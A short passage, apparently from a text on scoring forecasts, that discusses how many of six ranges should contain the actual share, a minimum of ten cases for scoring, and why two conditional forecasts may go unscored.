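About five of the six ranges should contain the actual share, although six is too few to judge a forecaster's skill well. Any forecast with fewer than ten cases should go unscored. Both conditional forecasts may well go unscored, because they apply only if a customer or insurer starts demanding the records.
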